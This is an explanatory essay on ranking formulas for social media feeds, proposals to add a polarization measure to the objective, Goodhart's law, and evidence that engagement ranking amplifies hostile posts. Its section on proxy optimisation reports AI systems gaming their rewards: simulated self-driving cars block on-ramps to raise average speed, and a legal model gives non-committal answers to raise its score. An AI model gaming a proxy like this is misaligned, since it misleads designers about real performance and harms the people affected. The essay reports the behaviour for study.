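# Polarization measures as objectives in recommender algorithms, and the risks of optimising a proxy metric

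## What does a recommender optimise, and what would it mean to add polarization?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user from a large pool. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all build their feeds with one. The system tries to maximise a quantity called its objective function, which on social media consists mostly of engagement: likes, replies, shares, time spent and other actions that a company can log. Critics worry that feeds built this way favour divisive material and so deepen political polarization. One proposed remedy is to measure polarization directly and include the measure in the objective function. People who share the worry disagree about whether that would reduce the harm or only make the measure unreliable.

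### How a feed gets its order

Early social media feeds needed little ranking because users simply saw what the accounts they subscribed to had posted. Platforms later added resharing, which let posts spread from person to person, and then algorithmic feeds, which use predictions about each user to choose what that user sees. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023) describes subscription, resharing and algorithmic feeds as idealised models that real platforms mix, with TikTok close to purely algorithmic. Ranking matters even where people still choose whom to follow, because they rarely scroll through their whole feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

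X has published more of its ranking code than its rivals, so it makes a convenient example. The software first gathers candidates. X (2026) describes its "For You" feed as a mix of posts from accounts the user follows and posts that machine learning retrieves from the rest of the platform. An unofficial reading of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, puts the candidates at a few thousand and the posts finally shown at 35. For every candidate, a model then predicts what this particular user would do with it: the chance of a like, a reply, a repost or a follow, but also of a mute, a block or a report. By the same reading there are about sixty such predictions. The ranking code multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

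$$\text{score}(u,p) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,p)$$

Here *u* is the user, *p* the post, *a* an action, *P* the predicted probability that the user takes the action, and *w* the weight on that action. Unwelcome actions such as blocking get negative weights. The software sorts the posts by score and, apart from some filtering, shows them in the feed in that order.

Almost everything politically important about the ranking formula is in its weights. After Twitter released its code in 2023, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* that a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the author answered 75 times as much. Those values are out of date, but they show how weights affect ranking. In an invented example, the model gives a post announcing that a local bridge has reopened a 20%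 chance of a like, 2% of a retweet and 1% of a reply, so the post scores 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.39. It gives a jibe at the opposing party a 5% chance of a like, 2% of a retweet and 4% of a reply, so the jibe scores 0.025 + 0.02 + 1.08 = 1.125. The jibe ranks higher, with nearly three times the score, although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it. The formula also gives grateful and abusive replies the same weight.

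The probabilities come from data, but people at the company set the weights and can change them whenever they like, which they often do. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter had already updated its file of weights once since releasing it. Researchers were dissatisfied with X's first code release of 2026, Engadget reported in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In August the company also published the parameters that weight the different signals, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

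Platforms do not rank by engagement alone, though. Jonathan Stray, the researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI who proposed adding polarization to the objective, told Hendrix (2021) in *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* that they had stopped doing so about five years earlier. They now mixed in dozens if not hundreds of other signals, he said, and he recalled Facebook reporting a 5% fall in time spent on its video product after it began to favour "meaningful social interactions". How much weight such signals carry is hard to judge from outside. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, still describe feeds as choosing items largely by the views, clicks and watch time they will probably generate. A polarization term would therefore be an unusually ambitious social consideration to add to a ranking formula, but not the first.

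### Why the formula needs stand-ins

A company may want revenue, contented users who come back next month, and perhaps a healthier public debate. The software can't use these goals directly to pick the next post for one person because, as Narayanan explains, nobody has a good way to connect so small a decision to its long-term effect. Engineers therefore optimise a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal they cannot measure directly, such as clicks, which are available within seconds. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on responsible AI, describes the designer's difficulty as expressing high-level concepts and values in low-level data such as clicks and comments.

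According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once someone turns it into a target. Engagement already draws this complaint, because people comment on things they despise and linger over things they regret seeing. The same problem applies to polarization. Nobody can directly measure how divided a society is, so whatever number goes into the formula (a survey score, a classifier's rating of a post, a pattern of likes across parties) will also be a proxy. Replacing a bad proxy with a better one may well be worth doing, but the better one will have the same weakness.

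### Which polarization, and which conflict

"Polarization" has several meanings, and anyone writing a formula for it would have to choose one. Issue polarization is the distance between groups' positions on policy. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people in the opposing political group. Either can exist without the other. Neighbours may disagree completely about taxes and still look after each other's children, or hold similar views on most policies and still loathe each other's parties.

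Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that affective polarization is the reasonable place to start measuring and intervening. They say disagreement on issues is not necessarily a problem, but hostility turns a specific, local quarrel into a general one about identity and raises the risk of violence. In their account, issue polarization becomes affective when people can no longer change what they think or say without losing relationships or identities that are central to them. They acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence connecting affective polarization with support for political violence or undemocratic norms. Someone who doubts that connection could still think mutual hostility is bad in itself, but the case for redesigning a feed to reduce it would be weaker.

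Conflict researchers make a parallel distinction between constructive conflict, which is over issues and between people who accept each other as legitimate opponents, and destructive conflict, which centres on hostility to the other group. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri cite the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who observed in 1969 that destructive conflict tends to expand until it no longer depends on what started it. The parties rely more on threat and deception and less on persuasion, and conciliatory members on each side lose influence to militant ones. Stray and his colleagues also draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, for whom democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight to win but accept the other side's right to do the same.

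This is why Stray does not want a feed that minimises conflict. He takes his aim from conflict transformation, a school of peacebuilding that treats conflict as a normal part of how societies change and tries to alter its form, whereas conflict resolution tries to end it. His example of a transformation is democracy, in which people vote instead of fighting. He told Hendrix that a good argument leaves both people clearer about where they disagree, with their respect for themselves and each other intact, even if they do not reach agreement.

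A platform's aim affects which measure of polarization it should use. If its objective penalised issue polarization, any feed that moved people towards the same opinions would count as an improvement, and a movement demanding an overdue reform would count as harm. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri call the suppression of all conflict authoritarian pacification, but they also don't want platforms to decide which side should win. A measure of hostility at least does not penalise disagreement itself. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023), which studies ranking that favours items approved of by people from groups that usually disagree, adopts the same aim and cites Stray for it.

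Not everyone will accept that hostility is the right thing to worry about. A few months after the attack on the US Capitol, Hendrix objected to Stray that a concern with "division" looks misplaced if one side is eroding democracy and people of colour are harmed as a result. Stray accepted nearly all of the premise, but replied that a functioning democracy needs both justice and peace, and that a peace which leaves the underlying injustices in place will not last. He added that the objection was a good summary of how one side sees the conflict, and that slightly less than half of the country has other concerns, which somebody will have to discuss whether or not they are valid. His reply answers the charge of indifference to justice, but leaves open whether a platform could lower hostility without also weakening justified anger, since both would count the same way in a single animosity score.

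### Stray's three uses of a polarization measure

*Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) argues that social media does not seem to be the main driver of polarization at the country level, but may still be a useful place to intervene. It considers changes to moderation (which content is available), ranking (who sees what) and the interface (which buttons and controls people have).

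In 2021, the popular remedy for polarization was to show people more content from the other side. Stray thought it could be improved by also selecting for civility, since contact with hostile opponents can make matters worse. But he doubted that even this would work reliably, because nobody had tried it at scale, as far as outsiders knew, and platforms operate in very different societies. The United States and Azerbaijan, for example, differ in which sources people trust and what the conflict looks like. If no fixed design can be relied on, someone has to keep checking the effects of the one in use. Stray describes three ways to use polarization measures, each giving the measure more influence over the recommender than the one before.

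The weakest use of a polarization measure is monitoring. A platform would track polarization continuously, for instance with the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group from 0 to 100. Stray told Hendrix that companies were "flying blind" and that, if they cared about polarization outcomes, the managers who make product decisions should at least be looking at them. A platform that monitors polarization might make changes after a bad result, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

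Next, a company could use the measure to evaluate product features. Engineers would give a new ranking rule or button to some users and withhold it from others, then compare the two groups on polarization as well as engagement before deciding whether to launch it. The measure now influences what the company builds, but people still make the decisions and can ask whether an improvement looks real.

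In the strongest use the measure enters the objective function and becomes a polarization objective. In its barest form this adds one term to the ranking formula:

$$\text{score}(u,p) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,p) - \lambda \, D(u,p)$$

*D* is a prediction of how much showing this post to this user would add to destructive conflict, and λ is the weight the company puts on avoiding that. If *D* is 0.1 for the invented post about the reopened bridge and 0.8 for the invented jibe, the jibe still ranks first when λ is 0.5, scoring 0.725 to the bridge post's 0.34. When λ is 1.5, the bridge post ranks first, scoring 0.24 to the jibe's −0.075. The order flips at a λ of 1.05, so the company's choice of λ decides how many replies justify a given amount of predicted hostility. The software applies that trade-off to every post it ranks, without a person reviewing individual cases. If engineers also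 train the system against this score, training will push it towards whatever lowers *D*.

Stray argues that it may be necessary to include polarization in the objective simply to stop the optimisation from creating conflict as a side effect. Any system that leaves polarization out has λ set to zero, so it has no penalty for increasing hostility. As he told Hendrix, "What you don't specify is left up to chance." Appeals to division do raise civic engagement, he argues, and activists and politicians knew this long before there were feeds. The peacebuilding literature calls people who exploit conflict for gain "conflict entrepreneurs", a term Stray uses without moral judgement, since it also fits the champions of good causes. A system instructed only to raise engagement could arrive at the same strategy by trial and error, even if no engineer intended it and nothing in the software represented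 conflict.

The argument holds only if divisive posts earn more of the engagement that the formula counts and the engagement terms are hard to fix in a simpler way. If a company could get most of the benefit by cutting the weight on replies, it would not need *D*. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri regard reducing the weight of engagement signals on sensitive topics as the strategy with the most empirical support.

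Stray was uneasy about the strong version from the start. He expected it to lead to models that predict how particular items would polarize or depolarize particular people, which he called a scary thought, though he saw nothing illegitimate in trying to influence people, as education and public health do all the time. The 2022 *First Monday* version of *Designing recommender systems to depolarize* adds a warning to the 2021 preprint's abstract that using any metric as an optimization target may have harmful consequences. The same sentence goes on to make the proposal, so Stray evidently thought the danger was real but the step might be unavoidable.

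A year later, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri called for new public measures of conflict, agreed with people outside the companies, because counts of hate speech or angry reactions were not designed to distinguish destructive conflict from constructive conflict. They wanted platforms to test designs against these measures. They added that a flawed measure could still be useful, provided that nobody used it "strongly as a model objective".

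The two statements are compatible but in tension. The earlier one is only that a polarization objective may prove necessary, and the later one rules out only strong use, which leaves room for a small λ. But a weight too small to disturb the measure may also be too small to outweigh the replies that a good jibe attracts, as 0.5 was in the example. A weight large enough to change the feed rewards the system for finding posts that score well on *D* without improving how people regard each other. Is there a range in between where the term restrains the pursuit of engagement and the measure still means what it did before? If not, can people restrain that pursuit instead by watching the measure and adjusting the design by hand?

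## Why does optimising a proxy metric go wrong?

A platform that gives a polarization measure weight in its ranking formula faces a problem that was described long before social media. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces it to Keith Hoskin in 1996, while *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) traces it to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. The closely related Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's, according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). It holds that the more a society relies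 on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt that number.

None of these sayings explains why the link between a proxy and the goal breaks, or how badly. Sometimes optimising the proxy achieves less than the score suggests, and sometimes it leaves everyone worse off than not optimising at all. A company choosing the weight λ on its polarization term needs to know which to expect.

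### Goodhart's law has at least four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant separate the failures by cause. In regressional Goodhart, selecting the highest proxy scores also favours cases whose scores are inflated by error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, strong selection leads to cases unlike those where people observed the link between proxy and goal. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits stops tracking storm damage in the most destructive storms.

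Causal Goodhart happens when acting on the system changes the relationship between the metric and the goal, as when a company puts so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the metric with goals of their own. In a common story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras. Regressional and extremal failures can occur even when someone chooses from a fixed set of options, but causal and adversarial failures occur only if the system or the people in it react. This can happen in a feed because the people who write posts notice what ranks well.

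### A noisy measure disappoints but usually does no harm

The regressional case has exact arithmetic. Let the measure *M* be the true value *V* plus an independent error *Z*, with both normally distributed around zero. By a formula that Gao and colleagues prove, the expected true value of an item that scores *m* is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

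If the true value has variance 1 and the error has variance 3, an item scoring 4 on the measure has an expected true value of 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the other three points are expected error. The measure's standard deviation is 2, so a score of 4 puts the item in roughly the top 2%, but its true value is on average only one standard deviation above the mean.

That gain is small, but selecting on the score isn't harmful. An item scoring 8 has an expected true value of 2, so higher scores remain better on average however hard one selects. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the variances can discount the score. Discounting corrects the forecast but doesn't improve the choice, because dividing every score by four leaves the items in the same order. Improving the choice requires a measure with less error. With an error variance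 of 1, an item in the same top 2% would have an expected true value of about 1.4.

All of this assumes that the error does not have a heavy-tailed distribution. Normal distributions almost never produce values far beyond the rest, but heavy-tailed ones, such as the distribution of wealth, occasionally do. As a simplified example, suppose a classifier rates 999 posts in every 1,000 accurately and gives the remaining one a gigantic score regardless of its quality. If an editor selects the top tenth of posts by score, one in every hundred selected is misrated, which hardly matters. But if the editor selects only the top thousandth, every selected post is misrated, and their average quality is the same as that of posts in general.

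Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of items above a cut-off falls back to the average for all items as the cut-off rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, so stricter selection makes the outcome worse. Kwa and colleagues also examined two models that score chatbot answers and found the scores consistent with light tails, but a hostility classifier would need its own test. Their reassuring theorems about light tails also require the error to be independent of the true value, which they think it probably is not in practice.

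### Optimisation drains whatever the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it is incomplete, even if it is measured without error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose proxy includes only some of them. The designer always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited and each attribute has a minimum value. The machine keeps reallocating resources to increase its proxy.

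If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the machine could score higher by shifting a little from it to an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled. This happens even without malice, as long as the resources have another use. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a similar proof by Wang and Huang that agents under evaluation must under-invest in the qualities the evaluation omits.

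Suppose a feed divides 12 units of attention among entertainment, usefulness, accuracy and civility. Its true value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so each extra unit given to one of them adds less than the last. An even split gives the highest possible value, 4√3, or about 6.93. If the feed instead optimises a proxy that counts only entertainment and usefulness, it gives 6 units to each and none to accuracy or civility, and its true value falls to 2√6, or about 4.90.

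The same proxy may do some good on the way there. Suppose that the feed starts out dull but well-mannered, and the machine gradually moves attention from accuracy and civility to the two attributes it can see:

| Entertainment, usefulness, accuracy, civility | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 2.00 | 6.47 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 6.93 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 4.47 | 6.47 |
| 6, 6, 0, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

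The proxy score rises at every step. True value also rises until the split is even, then falls, slowly at first. An engineer who watched only the proxy could not tell when true value began to fall.

The damage has a limit here because nothing can drop below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases without such a limit. Under two conditions, a machine that optimises any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough will push the designer's utility below any given level. First, some attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. Second, loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the feasible states that reach any given level of utility form a compact set). The second condition holds, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to both utility and cost, each further unit of an attribute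 adds less and less utility relative to its cost, and the cost of a further unit never approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the proxy includes, optimising it eventually leaves overall utility lower than it was at the start. The model makes the strong assumptions that nobody revises the proxy, that the system never stops optimising and that improving some attributes means sacrificing others. If a platform could increase civility without sacrificing anything else, or if civility rose along with usefulness, leaving it out of the proxy would matter much less.

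### Adding a missing measure can help, but it can also backfire

If engagement is an incomplete proxy, the obvious fix is to add the missing attribute. In the example, once the proxy includes accuracy, the machine gives 4 units to each of the proxy's three attributes, and the feed's value rises from 4.90 to 6.00. The case for adding a polarization objective follows the same reasoning.

Civility, however, is still at zero, and the feed's value of 6.00 is lower than the 6.47 in the table's third row, where the machine was using the narrower proxy but had not finished optimising it. If the engineers had added accuracy at that point and let the machine run to the end, it would have removed the last unit of civility and the feed would have lost value. In this example, adding accuracy is a clear gain only because the machine had already finished optimising the old proxy.

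The gain also depends on the quality of the new measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a study of agents trained on nine deliberately flawed proxies, sorts the flaws into wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope, any of which could erase the gain. For example, if the designers weight accuracy *w* times as heavily as each of the other two named attributes, the machine gives it *w*² times as many units. The feed is then worth more than its old value of 4.90 only if *w* is below 4. At a weight of 5, accuracy gets 11.1 of the 12 units and the feed is worth 4.67, so the designers would have done better to leave accuracy out.

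Measuring the wrong concept can do more damage. Suppose the designers choose a sensible weight but measure accuracy by counting links to sources, and the machine puts its 4 units into links. If the links add no accuracy, the feed is worth 4.00, compared with 4.90 without the measure. If half of those units improve accuracy, the feed is worth 5.41. The measure breaks even when about a fifth of the units improve accuracy, so a fairly poor measure can still be worth having. But the share has to be that high after the machine has optimised the measure, and by then the machine will have found the links that are easiest to add. The measure's scope can also be wrong. A check that covered only English-language posts would leave accuracy out of the proxy in every other language.

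A subtler mistake is to reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can wait at an intermediate stage or go on to the final goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives just a twentieth of the final reward for every moment at the intermediate stage, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there and never reach the goal.

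### Experiments show the true score rising and then falling

The most careful measurements of overoptimisation come from chatbots. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict their choices, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Gao and colleagues studied how real quality changes as this score rises. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which answers it scored higher, optimised answers to score well on the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

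The simplest way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the chatbot writes *n* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* is the distance between the selected answers and the chatbot's original ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at a distance of α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself, the gold score also rose and then fell, but it followed a slightly different formula.

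Well-behaved noise cannot explain the fall in gold scores, because under noise alone a higher proxy score is always better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length and would keep rewarding it past the point where it helps. More training data improved the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a similar curve fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

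Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found the same failure outside chatbots, in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour. On roads full of human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy until the true result is worse than ordinary behaviour would have produced. In the traffic simulator, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, but the cars on the ramps stayed stuck. The penalty for commuting time was 25 times what it had been with ordinary driving. Every proxy tested had correlated with the true goal before optimisation, so a correlation in historical data is weak evidence that a measure will work as a target.

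Optimising a proxy can fail without making the real outcome worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a score for surface features, with no penalty for non-committal answers. Such answers are provably the best strategy under that score, and the model learned to give them. Its answers gained jargon and citations but stopped reaching conclusions, and its score rose with no improvement in correctness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proposes a practical warning sign of overoptimisation, where the proxy improves from one step to the next while independently assessed performance gets worse. It also warns that an exploit can raise the proxy while leaving quality unchanged, or be present from the start. The legal model fits the unchanged case. A platform that waited for hostility to rise before doubting its measure could fail to notice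 that a term in its objective was achieving nothing.

### How much optimisation is safe?

Gao's curves and the table of feeds both have a stretch in which optimising the proxy improves the real thing. The practical problem is to stay in it. One approach is to limit how far the system may move from its ordinary behaviour, because that is where people observed the proxy working. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. With both gains in standard deviations,

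$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$$

where *r* is the correlation between proxy and goal under ordinary behaviour. The χ² divergence measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old, with an especially heavy charge for doing things that used to be rare. The bound guarantees an improvement only while the proxy gain is more than √(1−*r*²) times the distance, √χ². For a correlation of 0.5, which is what the noisy measure with variances 1 and 3 has, that means 87% of the distance. For a correlation of 0.9 it is 44%. A weak proxy therefore has to earn nearly all of its movement away from the familiar, while a strong one has more room.

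A penalty on distance worked well in the traffic simulator. The commuting penalty fell to about half that of ordinary driving, close to what the cars achieved when trained on the true goal. But these results came from the best of several penalty strengths. The researchers could identify that strength because they could measure the true goal in the simulator, whereas engineers with only a proxy would have had to guess.

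Limiting how far a system moves from its ordinary behaviour can also fail. Kwa and colleagues show that, with heavy-tailed errors, a system can stay very close to its ordinary behaviour by KL divergence and still achieve an enormous average proxy score by very occasionally producing an output with an extremely high score. The true value need not improve at all. Capping the score prevents this, since a rare output can then add only a little to the average. Gao and colleagues were sceptical of KL penalties because, in their experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance.

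The amount of data also limits how far optimisation can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's type of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable true score grew only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this formula alone, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by about 40%. Their theory implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Since a gold model again stood in for people, the exact rate may not carry over to human judgements, let alone to a polarization survey. Still, the result suggests that collecting more labels only slowly raises the limit on safe optimisation.

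Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar view in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by examining the role of capability. They study agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount is both safe and useful. They also note that most reward hacking reported so far has been benign, and that designers could typically fix it by changing the objective. A feed ranker is very different from the agents they worry about, so their warning is less relevant to it than the evidence that a moderate optimiser can do some good.

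Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for an incomplete proxy. One is to forbid the machine to change any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a true gain, but it is hard to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed. The other is to let the designer revise the proxy as the world changes. At each step, the proxy should include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and the designer should replace it, or stop the machine, before the ranking of those attributes changes. Small steps then guarantee improvement, provided that the machine wastes no resources and acts slowly compared with the people overseeing it.

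In the table of feeds, such a designer would start with entertainment and usefulness and stop at the even split. Knowing when to stop requires seeing accuracy and civility fall, so someone must observe the attributes missing from the proxy, even if the machine never receives that data. Similarly, a small weight λ that keeps the feed close to its ordinary behaviour may well improve matters, but neither the feed's score nor the polarization term can show when the improvement has stopped. That requires a separate measurement of how people regard each other, which the system has not been able to optimise.

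## Does ranking for engagement increase conflict?

Stray's argument for a polarization objective assumes that ranking for engagement creates conflict as a side effect. This could mean that it shows people more divisive posts than they would otherwise see, or that it makes them more hostile to their political opponents. Researchers have found that engagement ranking adds a lot of hostile posts to people's feeds but changes how readers feel about their opponents very little. The effect on feeds is fairly easy to check, because researchers can compare a feed with the posts that a different one would have shown the same person. Measuring the effect on feelings takes an experiment in which some users get a different feed for weeks and then everyone answers a survey.

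### Facebook changed its weights twice

In 2018 Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions", which in practice meant giving more weight to comments and reshares. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed the company that year to complain. BuzzFeed constantly tested what made its content spread, and Peretti said that its most divisive material was now spreading furthest, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it. The journalists Hagey and Horwitz reported in 2021 that Facebook staff looked into the problem and found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

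Facebook later took predicted comments and shares out of its ranking formula for political content. Horwitz and colleagues reported in 2023 that visits to the platform then fell by 0.18% and angry-face reactions by more than half. Bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content declined too. When Facebook moved away from engagement ranking for health content, misinformation fell by 12% and negative interactions by 7%, according to a 2021 report by Klepper and Seitz.

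These results are relevant to whether a feed needs a polarization term. In the invented example of the reopened bridge and the partisan jibe, the jibe ranked first because the formula gave predicted replies far more weight than likes or retweets. Without replies in the formula, the bridge post scores 0.12 and the jibe 0.045, so the bridge post ranks first even though the formula doesn't measure hostility.

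The figures come from leaks and press reports, though, which cover a small sample of Facebook's experiments. Angry reactions are also a weak measure of how people feel about each other, since users may click the angry face less often just because their feed now contains less politics.

### Engagement ranking shows people more hostile posts

Outside researchers have since compared feeds directly. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users. They used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

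The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and expressed more animosity towards the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a shift of that size would move the average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Participants said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Labels of the tweets' content by the language model GPT-4 showed a similar pattern, so the result does not depend only on how partisans read the tweets.

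Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the chronological ones, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. The comparison may understate the algorithm's influence, because people tend to follow accounts that it has already shown them, and those accounts then fill the chronological feed. However, the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

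If people dislike the political posts that engagement selects, a platform could rank posts by what people say they want instead. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering each person's roughly twenty tweets according to whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But almost all of the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds.

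The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and about half had already been selected for engagement, so the pool may have lacked civil posts from opponents that readers would have welcomed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without animosity, hostile content fell considerably and readers did not see more from their own side. This suggests that a platform can't rely on user satisfaction to reduce hostility, and may have to measure hostility separately.

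Replies seem to be a large part of the problem. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Each user completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, including tolerance, dominance and hedonism. The researchers then compared the "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the user has chosen, with the algorithmic "For You" feed. Posts from followed accounts tended to match users' values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with them (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

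The mismatch appeared when people replied. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Epstein told the outlet that the algorithm seems to learn more from replies than from more common actions. If someone argues with an infuriating post, the system treats the reply as a sign of interest and recommends similar posts. The effect was stronger for Democrats. Epstein does not know why, but suggested that X may contain more right-wing content or that Democrats may be more willing to argue with posts they dislike.

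This study was observational, and a post can clash with someone's values without being hostile. A person who prizes humility may dislike boasting, for example. Still, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, conceded much of the point, writing that the model predicting replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" and that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". He said that the previous month X had boosted the reply prediction fifteenfold for posts by friends, which reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. That estimate is Bier's own, and X did not respond to 404 Media. If it is roughly right, changing one weight had a large effect, as it apparently had at Facebook.

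Engagement can also favour extreme content when nobody is angry. People with strong views tend to like and share more than moderates do, so a system that rewards those actions gives them more influence over what everyone else sees. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site to study this. A click adds one point to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a "highlight", their version of a like, adds

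$$1+\eta$$

points, where η is the extra reward for active engagement. With η at 100, one highlighted click counts as much as 101 ordinary ones. If the site also ranks news separately for left, centre and right, a few enthusiasts can decide what the moderates on their side see first.

D'Ignazi and colleagues simulated many settings of this system and then tested it on hundreds of people. Rewarding highlights and separating the rankings led people to click on more extreme news and widened the gap between what the left and the right chose. The experiment changed both features at once, so only the simulations can separate their effects. It measured what people read, which may have no lasting effect on what they think.

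Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports similar evidence about content from a field test on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, around the 2024 US election. An engagement-based feed amplified moral, emotional and toxic posts, and its users came to see politics as more polarized. A feed could therefore mislead people about how hostile others are even if it doesn't make them more hostile themselves.

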